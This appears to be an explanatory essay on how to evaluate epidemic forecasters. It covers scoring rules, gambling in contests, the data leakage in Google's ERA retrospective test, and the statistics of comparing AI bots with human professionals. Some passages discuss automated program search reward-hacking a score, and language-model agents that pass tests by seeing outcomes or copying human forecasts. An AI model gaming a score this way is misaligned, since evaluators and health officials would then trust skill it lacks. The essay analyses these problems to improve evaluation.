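Nicholas Reich and colleagues replied for the organisers by discussing how useful different scores are in public health. They had a reasonable concern, because a score that officials can't interpret may not help them choose a model. Bracher's answer was to rank teams by a proper score and publish more readable measures alongside it. CDC dropped the credit for neighbouring bins from the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter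 and the reply, and *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* confirms that only the correct bin counted from then on.

Bracher showed only that a team could have gained by gaming the score, and strongly doubted that any had done so on purpose. The more worrying possibility was that a team might do it by accident. Modellers often tune a method by trying many settings on old data and keeping whichever scores best. If the score is improper, they can end up with a dishonest forecast without intending to.

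### Large states, peaks and the log scale

The WIS measures error in number of admissions, so although it is a proper score, its average can mostly reflect how a model does in a few large places. If a forecaster is 10% off in a state with 2,000 admissions and in another with 20, the errors are 200 and 2, and the small state hardly affects the average. Similarly, a modest percentage error at the season's peak can outweigh a very bad forecast in October.

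Bosse and colleagues estimated how the WIS grew with the number of cases forecast, using the European COVID-19 hub ensemble's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead. Their fitted relationship implies that a forecast ten times as large had a WIS about 7.5 times as high.

They propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. An error on the log scale is roughly a percentage error, so a 10% error counts about the same in a large state as in a small one. The log error also measures how well the forecaster judged the epidemic's growth rate. Suppose one forecaster predicted 200 admissions, another predicted 800, and the outcome was 400. Each was wrong by a factor of two. On raw counts, the errors are 200 and 400, so the second forecaster gets twice the penalty. On the log scale, both errors are 0.69.

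If evaluators calculate the WIS first and take its logarithm afterwards, the score is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the true spread of outcomes was 1.0, but a forecaster got the best expected score by claiming a spread of 0.9.

To see how the change affects rankings, the team rescored seven models that had forecast both cases and deaths for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Rankings on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but rankings by average score changed noticeably. Scoring on raw counts most heavily penalized models that kept predicting a rise after the peak. Scoring on the log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a rise, when counts were still low. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

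Switching to the log scale can also change whether forecaster A or B ranks higher. A has the better average on the log scale until surges come in about 39% of weeks, compared with 31% on raw counts. The threshold is higher because the log scale penalizes A less for missing a surge to 150 and penalizes B more for a range that stretches down to 50. If surges come in 35% of weeks, B scores better on raw counts but A scores better on the log scale. Both scores are proper, so we can't use propriety to decide which forecaster is better.

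The log scale has its own distortions. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators add a small number, usually 1, to every count. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead, the smallest places had the most influence on the average. A forecast range that includes zero also becomes very wide on the log scale, which worsened the score of the European hub's baseline. Bracher and colleagues argue that large counts should dominate because they include most of the patients. A health department worried about full hospitals might reasonably agree, but one watching for the start of an outbreak would learn more from the log scale. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both scales. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* used log-scale relative WIS to judge the hospital seasons.

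### When a program searches for a better score

The choice of scale matters more when software tunes the model, as in Google's outbreak-forecasting system. A team of epidemiologists might try a few dozen versions of a model and reject any that make no sense. An automated search can try far more, and it keeps programs based on their scores. If a program can score well without forecasting well, the search is likely to find it, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking.

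*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward hacking with ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The ablations used past data and were separate from the system's live forecasts in 2025–26. In these tests, the system did not reward-hack when its target was a distance on the log scale.

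Scoring on the log scale might help because of how the WIS is calculated. On raw counts, a program could improve its score a lot by fitting the peaks in a few large states and neglecting everything else. On the log scale, it has to do reasonably well in many places and in quiet weeks too, so it gains less from any one trick. But a program can also be tuned to the log-scale score, and a longer search or a more capable model might find weaknesses in that score that these experiments did not reveal.

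Martinson and colleagues also added an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement. A score can't show this, because a program described as modeling how infection spreads might be accurate for some other reason.

The result is partly encouraging for people trying to check a superhuman forecaster, because nobody had to forecast better than the system to choose a better target. Choosing one did require understanding what the score rewarded, which the FluSight organisers had not fully done when they gave credit for neighbouring bins.

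### Why a prize for first place rewards gambling

Even a strictly proper score stops rewarding honesty if forecasters care only about coming first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters compete on one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever it does happen, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0225.

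Competitors do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, run by the data-science company Kaggle. He told the company that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. According to Paleka and colleagues, the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring his answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

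The gamble is more effective when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a presidential election in which each party has an even chance, and 100 policy questions each have a 90% chance of a yes under one party and 10% under the other. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly can expect a score of 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler's average is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If two gamblers pick different parties, the honest forecaster almost never comes first.

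A team could make a similar bet on a flu season. If it thinks a severe season has a 40% chance, it could forecast one in every state as if it were certain. This is tempting even without a cash prize, because a research group or company gets more attention for first place than for fourth. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's language models gamble in this way, since their answers may not be consistent enough. But a developer who enters several models and promotes the winner gets much the same effect even if no model gambles.

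The simplest remedy is to reward each forecaster for its own score instead of its rank. Organisers often prefer a single prize because it is cheaper to run and attracts more publicity, so Witkowski and colleagues looked for an honest way to award one. They proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, and scores between 0 and 1 where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning is

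(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance rises in step with their own proper score, so exaggerating lowers their chance of winning. In the two-person example, with 1 minus the Brier score as the proper score, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

However, the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. To fix this, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster almost always wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if news about one event gives forecasters no information about the others. Flu admissions in Ohio and Indiana tend to rise together, so a hub couldn't rely on it.

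Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. A gambler might guess one election correctly but is unlikely to keep doing so. Testing over several periods is easier for a hub because it already runs every year.

Gambling may also do less harm when organisers combine the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, but argue that the best methods of combining forecasts beat simple averages and can make good use of honest reports. Either way, the accuracy of the average doesn't show whether the winner can be trusted.

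### What each error costs

Even an honest forecaster that has earned its lead may not be the best one for a particular user, because the score doesn't include how much an error harms the person who acts on the forecast. An average Brier score, for example, gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly, but has no special knowledge of the coin flips, averages about 0.125. One that has no special knowledge of the rare events, but does somewhat better on the coin flips, gets a better score of about 0.1, since lower is better. If the rare events are pandemics, most governments would prefer the first forecaster.

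Proper scores can also rank forecasts of a single dangerous week differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds for a day when patients need 190. The first averages 60 with a wide spread, and the second averages 80 with a narrower one. The log score ranks the first higher because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The WIS ranks the second higher because more of its range was close to 190. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the two WIS values as 105.3 and 88.9. A hospital that prepared for the 95% level would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the WIS seems the better guide here. But Bracher and colleagues add that the log score may suit users for whom a single badly wrong forecast would be very harmful, and that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of errors.

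The WIS penalizes a forecast equally for predicting one admission too many or one too few, but few hospitals would consider those errors equally bad. Patients can die if a hospital prepares too few beds. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) points out that preparing too many also does harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals made room by postponing planned surgery and other treatment, which may have harmed the patients who had to wait.

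Suppose a hospital can take 140 flu patients a week. Opening an extra ward costs 10 units, counting the postponed operations, and a surge without the ward costs 100. The manager should open the ward whenever the chance of more than 140 patients is above 10%. Forecaster A puts that chance at 2.5%, so a manager who trusts A never opens the ward. Forecaster B's intervals are consistent with any chance from 2.5% to 25%. If B puts it at 15%, a manager who trusts B opens the ward every week.

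If surges to 150 come in 20% of weeks, following A costs an average of 20 units a week, compared with 10 for B. Yet A has the better WIS, 9.5 against 10.6. At another hospital, where opening the ward costs 30 units, the manager would not open it under either forecast, so the two would be equally useful.

Users can adjust a score to reflect which errors matter most to them. The WIS remains proper if they change the weights on its intervals, and a related score lets them give higher values more weight than lower ones. But they can't score only the weeks in which admissions surged, because a forecaster would then do best by predicting a surge every week.

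A health department could also use the hubs' archives to test the models more directly. It could take each model's past forecasts, apply its own rule for when to act, and add up the harm that the resulting decisions would have caused. Someone would still have to decide how many postponed operations are as bad as one patient without a bed.

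## Can a forecaster be tested on the past?

A new forecaster has no past predictions to score, but its developers can run a retrospective test, in which it "predicts" a season that is already over. Such a test takes days instead of months, and developers can repeat it for every season that has data. They can also see how the forecaster would have handled an earlier pandemic, without waiting for the next one.

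The danger is information leakage, where the forecaster uses information that nobody had on the date of the supposed forecast. The leak in Google's test of its outbreak-forecasting system, ERA, was much less obvious than accidentally giving a program next week's admissions, which most developers would notice. The study had 42 authors and went through two rounds of review at *Nature*, but it took two outside epidemic forecasters to show how much the leak mattered.

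### How ERA writes a forecasting program

ERA needs a task with a numerical score, such as forecasting COVID-19 admissions with the lowest possible WIS. The user describes the task to the language model and can add a research idea, such as a summary of a published method. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. ERA then returns the program to the model with its score and output, and prompts the model for a better version. The tree search keeps every version, so it can return to an old one if revisions of a newer one stop improving the score.

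At each step, ERA has to choose which version to develop next. If it always chose the best so far, it could spend all its effort on small changes to one idea. It therefore uses a rule adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. In its usual form, the rule gives each version a priority:

priority = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the version's score, scaled so that higher is better. N is the number of versions tried so far, and n is the number of times the search has built on this version. P is a weight for how promising the version looks in advance, and c sets how much the search explores.

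Suppose the search has tried 100 versions, c is 1, and every version has the same weight, 1/100. A version that scores 0.80 and has had 20 attempts at improvement gets a priority of 0.80 + 0.1/21, or about 0.805. A version that scores 0.77 but has had one attempt gets 0.77 + 0.1/2 = 0.82, so the search develops the lower-scoring version next.

The team says in its replies to referees, published in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, that scores stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 versions. Some team members had spent about six months tuning the system on data-science contests before trying it on scientific problems.

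A program in this loop can score well because its method is good or because the data contain something they shouldn't. The loop doesn't check which is the case, so people have to.

### The claim for the 2024–25 season

The team tested ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season in 14 steps spaced two weeks apart. In each step, it ran a new search, chose a program by its score on the previous six weeks, and tested that program on the next three. In one step, for example, the search scored programs on forecasts dated 2 November to 7 December 2024, and the chosen program made forecasts dated 14, 21 and 28 December. The forecasts covered 52 states and territories up to four weeks ahead. The team called the series of chosen programs Google Retrospective.

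According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Google Retrospective had an average WIS of about 26, against 29 for the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, which few models beat. It also beat every individual team.

The team also compared many ERA programs on forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. This time Google Retrospective did worse than the hub's ensemble, averaging 14.39 against 12.85. The best program, a hybrid of two hub teams' methods, averaged 11.63. The team told the referees that it had picked these dates blindly and happened to have chosen a period of poor performance.

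Testing each program on later weeks than those used to choose it is a good, standard precaution, but it doesn't control which version of the data the program uses. The team described the task as forecasting from "lagged and noisy real-time data", yet it ran the test on data available on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had had months to correct the winter's figures.

### Why hindsight gives better data

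Hospital counts change after publication because some reports arrive late and staff reclassify some cases. CDC's later count for the peak week of the 2025–26 flu season was at least a fifth higher than its first.

Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for a week, late reports then raise that figure to 100, and the next week's true count is 105. A forecaster who assumes in real time that next week will match the latest count predicts 60 and misses by 45. Someone who uses the same method months later starts from the revised 100 and misses by 5. The second forecast looks nine times as accurate, although neither forecaster showed any skill.

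When a retrospective forecast competes with forecasts that teams made live, its apparent lead therefore has two parts:

apparent lead = data advantage + skill advantage

The data advantage is how much the live teams' scores would have improved if they had used the revised data. The skill advantage is how much better the new system does than those teams when everyone uses the revised data. In the example, the apparent lead of 40 is all data advantage. Each side's average WIS doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each advantage.

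Researchers can estimate how much better data would improve forecasts by running the same models on the data available at the time and on the complete data. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for COVID-19, flu and RSV. The researchers ran two models every week from May to October 2025 and later compared the results with an analysis of the season's complete data. They concluded that the real-time work had done reasonably well, so later revisions to the data don't always make forecasts unreliable. How much revisions matter depends on how a country collects its data.

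Live forecasters also put a lot of work into dealing with unreliable figures. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a hub where every data series could later be revised. Its forecasters therefore added a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest figures will be once all the reports are in. The nowcasts were good overall, but some models gave estimates that were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. In the United States, Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a report that tracks flu models during the season, has a section on the states with the largest recent revisions, where forecasters may need to replace the official figure.

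A test on corrected data skips this part of the job. It may also lead a search to pick the wrong programs. A program that relies heavily on the newest figure is accurate on corrected data, where that figure is right, but could do badly in a live week when half the hospitals haven't reported yet.

### How two outsiders found the leak

Johannes Bracher had earlier shown how teams could game FluSight's lenient score. He and Sebastian Funk, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, started from two clues in Google's published results. One was the forecast date of 28 December 2024, when Google Retrospective had an average WIS of 49 and the ensemble had 73. That date accounted for 28% of the season's total gain, and it fell in the holidays, when hospital reporting is least reliable.

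The other clue was that in the plots for several places, especially Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started at a level that didn't match the data points just before them. Expert teams would be unlikely to keep making that mistake, but the plots would look like this if the teams had seen different numbers at the time.

Bracher and Funk considered these clues only suggestive, so they obtained the data from Google's team. For 1,430 combinations of state and week, they compared the latest figure available on the forecast date with its final value. In the nine combinations with the largest corrections, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and Google Retrospective's was 88.

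Those nine cases were 0.6% of the total but produced 20% of Google's gain. Its average lead of 3.2 points over 1,430 cases adds up to about 4,580 points, and the nine cases contributed 9 × 101 = 909 of them.

Bracher and Funk then grouped all the cases by how much the last data point had changed, and calculated Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's in each group.

| Later change in the last data point | Share of cases | Google's relative WIS |
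|---|---:|---:|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Over 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts tied with the ensemble's when the figure available to the live teams was almost right, but were 31% better when that figure later changed by more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk concluded that leakage explained virtually all of the 11% gain, though they still found matching the ensemble impressive.

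The tie is strong evidence, because real skill should also have shown up in weeks when the data were sound. But the table doesn't prove that Google had no advantage in skill. Google was still 8% better where the last figure changed by only 1% to 5%, and 6% better across all cases with changes of up to 10%. When Bracher and Funk instead sorted the cases by the number of admissions added or removed, the lead was 2% across cases with changes of up to ten admissions. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and a good forecaster might gain most in hard weeks. Rerunning ERA's programs on the figures that were public on each date could settle the matter.

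Information from the test period may also have leaked slightly into the choice of programs. A forecast dated 7 December covers several weeks, so most of its outcomes were still unknown when the test forecasts dated 14 December were due. The team's table of dates lists all four forecast weeks for every step, but doesn't show whether the search left out outcomes not yet known at that point. If the search used those outcomes, it selected programs partly by how well they did in the test period. The tie in the weeks with sound data suggests that any such advantage was small.

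Google's team disclosed in the paper's methods section that the study ignored differences in the data available on each forecast date. But in the supplement, the team attributed the gains to better prediction "across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts", and the reanalysis contradicts that. Bracher and Funk offered to link any reply from the team in their manuscript, but the manuscript contains no such link.

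### Why the referees missed it

No referee in the *Peer Review File* mentions data revisions. The one who came closest, whom the team called a domain expert, asked for plots of the places and periods where ERA had gained most. That was the right place to look, but the referee wanted to rule out luck, because a low, flat and confident forecast can score very well when COVID-19 is quiet. The team added plots and said these confirmed that the gains were real.

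Another referee asked about reward hacking and spurious correlations. The team replied that people had read the code and that the test results had been kept separate from the search. Both are sensible safeguards, but neither would have caught this leak, because it was in the data the programs started from, not in their code.

Some referees objected to the paper's broad claims, and the team changed "superhuman performance" to "expert-level performance" in the introduction. The correction was fair but unrelated to the hospital data.

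To find the flaw, someone had to ask what the figure for late December had looked like at the time. A person can ask that without being able to forecast as well as ERA. Bracher and Funk knew how hospital counts are produced and when they go wrong, so they could check a result they might not have been able to match.

Their method should also work on stronger forecasters. A checker can find where a new system's lead is largest and ask whether it had information there that its rivals lacked. A concentrated lead is only a reason to investigate, since a truly superhuman forecaster might also have its largest lead in the hardest weeks.

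But the check depended on the developers sharing their forecasts and on a record of what the figures had been on each date. A company that kept its forecasts private could have reported the same 11%, and outsiders would have had only the clues. Even with the data, the reanalysis came out after *Nature* had published the paper. It showed that the test was unsound but couldn't show how well the system would do in a fair one.

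### The live test in 2025–26

Martinson and colleagues were already running a fair test when they answered the referees in February 2026. They entered forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV throughout the 2025–26 season, under the hubs' usual deadlines. Their system had to use the same incomplete figures as everyone else, and it couldn't have seen the outcomes because they hadn't happened yet.

The team had also changed the system. In the retrospective study, it searched for new code every two weeks and used only the winner. For the live season, it aimed for code that would work in all places and all weeks for a given disease, and it combined several machine-written models, which used a variety of methods, into an ensemble. A program that won the search by luck does less damage in an ensemble because the forecast doesn't depend on that program alone.

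Outsiders could follow the entry during the season. In February, CDC (2026) published forecast charts that list Google_SAI-FluEns among the entries for Alabama. Delphi lists the same model and a second Google entry, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR.

On 30 September 2026, CDC published its official evaluation of flu forecasts submitted between 22 November 2025 and 20 May 2026. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, announced the same day that Google's model had come first. CDC's own FluSight ensemble ranked 7th of the 39 models that qualified and was one of only 12 models that outperformed the baseline in every jurisdiction.

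According to Bracher and Funk, Google's ensemble also topped the real-time leaderboard for COVID-19, where the retrospective claim had been in doubt. Unlike in the retrospective comparison, the competing models had the same data.

It led for RSV too, although the search had little past data on RSV admissions to use when it wrote its programs. Forecasters call this a cold start. A new outbreak would pose a similar but more extreme problem, though RSV is a familiar seasonal virus, unlike a new pathogen.

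Martinson and colleagues describe their results more cautiously than one might expect from the rankings, reporting that their ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the hubs' ensembles. One team member, Nicholas Reich, heads the laboratory that launched the US COVID-19 hub with CDC. The team was therefore not entirely outside the hubs, but anyone can check the scores using the public archives.

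The live success doesn't validate the 11% claim, because it came from a revised system in another season, and Bracher and Funk point out that models' relative performance can change a lot over time. But the flawed test didn't show that ERA was a poor forecaster either. A health official who dismissed the system after reading the reanalysis would have ignored what turned out to be the season's best flu model.

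### Language models that may already know the answer

A numerical forecasting program uses only the data that people give it, so leaks are fairly easy to trace. A language-model agent is trained on much of the internet and can usually search the rest. Paleka and colleagues warn about uncertain training cutoffs, search results that reveal outcomes, and copied human forecasts.

A training cutoff is the date when, according to the developer, a model's training text ends. Testers rely on it when they choose questions about later events. But the stated date may be imprecise, and a later round of training can add newer text. If a model with a stated October cutoff was trained on a few articles from November, it may appear to predict a November election result that those articles reported. Testers can't easily rule this out, because most developers don't publish their training data.

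Search creates a similar problem. To test an agent on a question from March, testers must show it the web as it was in March. Filtering by date helps, but an article can keep its original date after an editor updates it. The choice of results can also reveal the answer. For example, a search for struggling banks, limited to early 2023, may put an obscure article about one bank at the top because thousands of people read it after the bank collapsed.

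A few leaks can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent knows nothing about 100 yes-or-no questions and answers 50% to each, for a Brier score of 0.25. If it finds the outcomes of 20 questions through search and answers those with certainty, its average score falls to 0.20. That is a 20% improvement without any forecasting skill, nearly twice the relative gain that Google's team reported for COVID-19.

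The list of questions can also leak answers. If testers in 2026 collect questions that have already resolved, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be among them only because it happened. An agent that notices this can safely answer yes.

Copying is a different problem because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. An agent finds the current price on a prediction market, or a superforecaster's published estimate, and repeats it with small changes. This can happen in a live test too, as when an AI system forecasting Federal Reserve decisions relied on market-based trackers. The agent's score is real, but it mostly measures the skill of the people the agent copied.

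ERA also borrowed from people, since it started from methods that hub teams had described in public. But its programs would still run if every human team stopped forecasting, whereas an agent that copies a market is of little use on a question that no market covers.

Developers know about these problems. One of the ERA team's referees complained that it had compared ERA with outdated rivals on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for forecasting many kinds of data series. The team replied, in the *Peer Review File*, that it had used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because it could be sure that the test data were not in that model's training set. A newer Gemini model might have trained on the data, or on solutions that people had posted online. The benchmark's organisers tightened their rules in August 2025 because test data had leaked into the training of many competing models.

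A language model can't forecast an event it has already read about, so each new generation of models, having read more, makes some old tests useless. A superhuman forecaster built on a language model would probably have read about nearly everything in the historical record.

In principle, the same worry applies to ERA. A language model that had read about the winter of 2024–25 could write a program suited to that winter. But ERA's output is code, which is much easier to inspect than an agent's memory. A reader could look for suspicious details, such as a fixed date for the peak.

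### The price of waiting

Live tests prevent any leak of the outcome, but they are slow. More than ten months passed between the first flu forecasts of the 2025–26 season and CDC's evaluation. AI systems change considerably in that time, and developers may have replaced a system before its evaluation appears. ERA's published results all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by April 2026 the team was adding comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

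People can test a seasonal flu forecaster on a new season within a year, but they may wait decades for the next pandemic. A government can't wait that long to decide whether to trust a pandemic forecaster, so its only option is to test the forecaster on past pandemics, even if that is a poor test.

Testers can improve a test on past data by reconstructing what forecasters knew at the time. Some public archives keep dated snapshots of health data, so a tester can give a program the figures as they stood on 28 December, errors included. Bracher and Funk consider this essential for any retrospective test. They also mention EpiBenchmark, a new tool that retrieves such snapshots and freezes them so that others can repeat a test. Economists have the same difficulty because governments also revise economic statistics.

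Many older outbreaks can't be used to test a forecaster this way because nobody saved snapshots at the time. Snapshots also can't remove what a language model has already read about an outbreak, or what its developers remember. Developers who know that a winter had two waves may unintentionally try more methods that handle two waves well.

A retrospective test is still useful for rejecting bad forecasters. Leaks usually make a forecaster look better than it is, so a failure is more informative than a success. The nine ERA programs that did worse than the COVID-19 hub's baseline could use revised figures, while the baseline had only the original ones, so the team could discard those programs without waiting for another winter.

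## How many forecasts does it take to establish a lead?

A fair live test can still rank two forecasters in the wrong order, because the better one loses many individual questions through bad luck. Luck evens out over enough questions, but when two good forecasters are close in skill, it takes a very large number to show which is better.

### Why a small lead takes so many questions

Suppose an AI's Brier score is better than a person's by 0.01 on average. On a single question, the gap is usually much larger and can favor either one. If the AI says 70% and the person says 60%, the AI's score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't.

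The standard deviation measures this scatter and is roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose it is 0.15 for the difference between these two forecasters. The average over n independent questions varies less, with a standard error of 0.15/√n. After 100 questions the standard error is 0.015, which is still larger than the lead, and the worse forecaster has about a one-in-four chance of being ahead.

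Organisers planning a contest have to decide how much error they can accept. The usual rule is to announce a lead only if equally good forecasters would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For that, the average gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Organisers also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a lead that really exists. This chance is the contest's statistical power, and raising it to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors. The true lead therefore has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

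number of questions = (2.8 × standard deviation / lead)² = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,760

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many questions, or about 7,000. A contest with only 100 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.042, but would usually miss a much smaller one.

The calculation assumes a paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and evaluators subtract one score from the other on each question. A surprising outcome gives nearly everyone a bad score, and the subtraction removes most of that shared bad luck. Suppose each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the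 forecasters answered separate questions, there would be no shared luck to remove, and each would have to answer about 9,800 questions.

### Why thousands of hub scores count as a few dozen

In a flu hub, a team that forecasts four weeks at a time for 53 places, in 26 weekly rounds, produces 5,512 scored forecasts in one season. That is well over 1,760, but the formula requires independent questions, and these are far from independent.

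In the scoring example, forecaster A gives narrow ranges and B gives wide ones. When flu surges across the Midwest, B's wide ranges help it beat A in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois in the same week. If the surge lasts three weeks, B wins in all three. Each round of forecasts also looks four weeks ahead, so hubs collect up to four forecasts of the same week's admissions, and a single surprising week can affect four rounds of scores. Pairing removes the errors that A and B share, but it doesn't remove B's advantage in a surge, which is a difference between them and affects all these scores at once.

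If n scores all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent scores:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose the differences between two models have a correlation of 0.3 for any pair of places. The 53 places then count as 53 / (1 + 52 × 0.3), or about 3.2 independent places. Adding thousands of counties would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the four horizons have a correlation of 0.7, they count as about 1.3 independent horizons. If each week has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further week, 26 weeks count as about 9 independent weeks.

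Multiplying the three gives the equivalent of fewer than 40 independent forecasts out of 5,512, so the real uncertainty in the average is about 12 times what an evaluator would calculate by treating every score as independent. The correlations here are invented, though anyone could estimate the real ones from a hub's archive. Still, a few weeks clearly can decide a season's result. In Google's retrospective COVID-19 test, one forecast date accounted for 28% of the total gain.

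### Tests that allow for shared errors

An evaluator can start by averaging the difference between two models over all places and horizons, which leaves one number per week. Neighbouring weeks still err together. Economists often deal with this using the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the covariance between nearby weeks, a measure of how far they vary together. For T weeks,

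(standard error)² = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 2γ₃ + …) / T

Here γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences, γ₁ is the covariance between differences one week apart, γ₂ is the covariance between differences two weeks apart, and so on. Four-week-ahead forecasts made up to three weeks apart cover overlapping periods, so an evaluator should include at least the first three covariances. With the weekly correlations above, those three terms make the standard error about 66% larger.

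Another method is to group neighbouring weeks into blocks and calculate how often a lead this large would arise if chance alone decided which model did better in each block. This method makes few assumptions, but one season provides little evidence. A 24-week season has only six four-week blocks. If two models are equally good, one of them will lead in all six blocks about 3% of the time, which just passes the 5% test. One will lead in at least five about 22% of the time, so winning five of the six is weak evidence that a model is better.

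Language-model agents answer more varied questions, which makes their scores more independent, but not fully so either. Many of ForecastBench's dataset questions are about share prices, and a market crash moves most of those together. ForecastBench gives a system a preliminary rank after about ten days, so that rank may largely reflect one week's news.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The FutureEval tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, are the closest contest to a fair paired comparison between people and AI. They pit language-model agents, called bots, against professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that counted, and ten professionals forecast 99 of them (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and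 whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March.

Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had used the 99 questions that both groups answered, some bots would have made the team through luck on the same questions that decided the contest. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another.

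For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives each tournament's average score with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data.

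| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% probability, the bots typically gave it 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to luck, since the two intervals are far apart.

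*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the professionals were better. The gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which I used to calculate the last interval in the table. The summer gap was the smallest so far, but the measurement was less precise than in spring, and either team could really have been several points better. The change since spring could also easily be chance (p = 0.784).

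More tournaments wouldn't settle such a close contest before the bots went out of use. The spring interval implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the professionals' true lead was 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years.

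In the spring data, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, and two equally matched teams would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But many of the bots' wins were larger, which brought the teams close together in average score and left neither with a clear lead on that measure. The average may matter to someone who relies on hundreds of forecasts, but someone who needs only one may care about how often each team did better.

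Rankings of individuals depend even more on luck, because each person or bot is another chance for an unusual result. Nine of the ten professionals scored above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

### The Metaculus Cups

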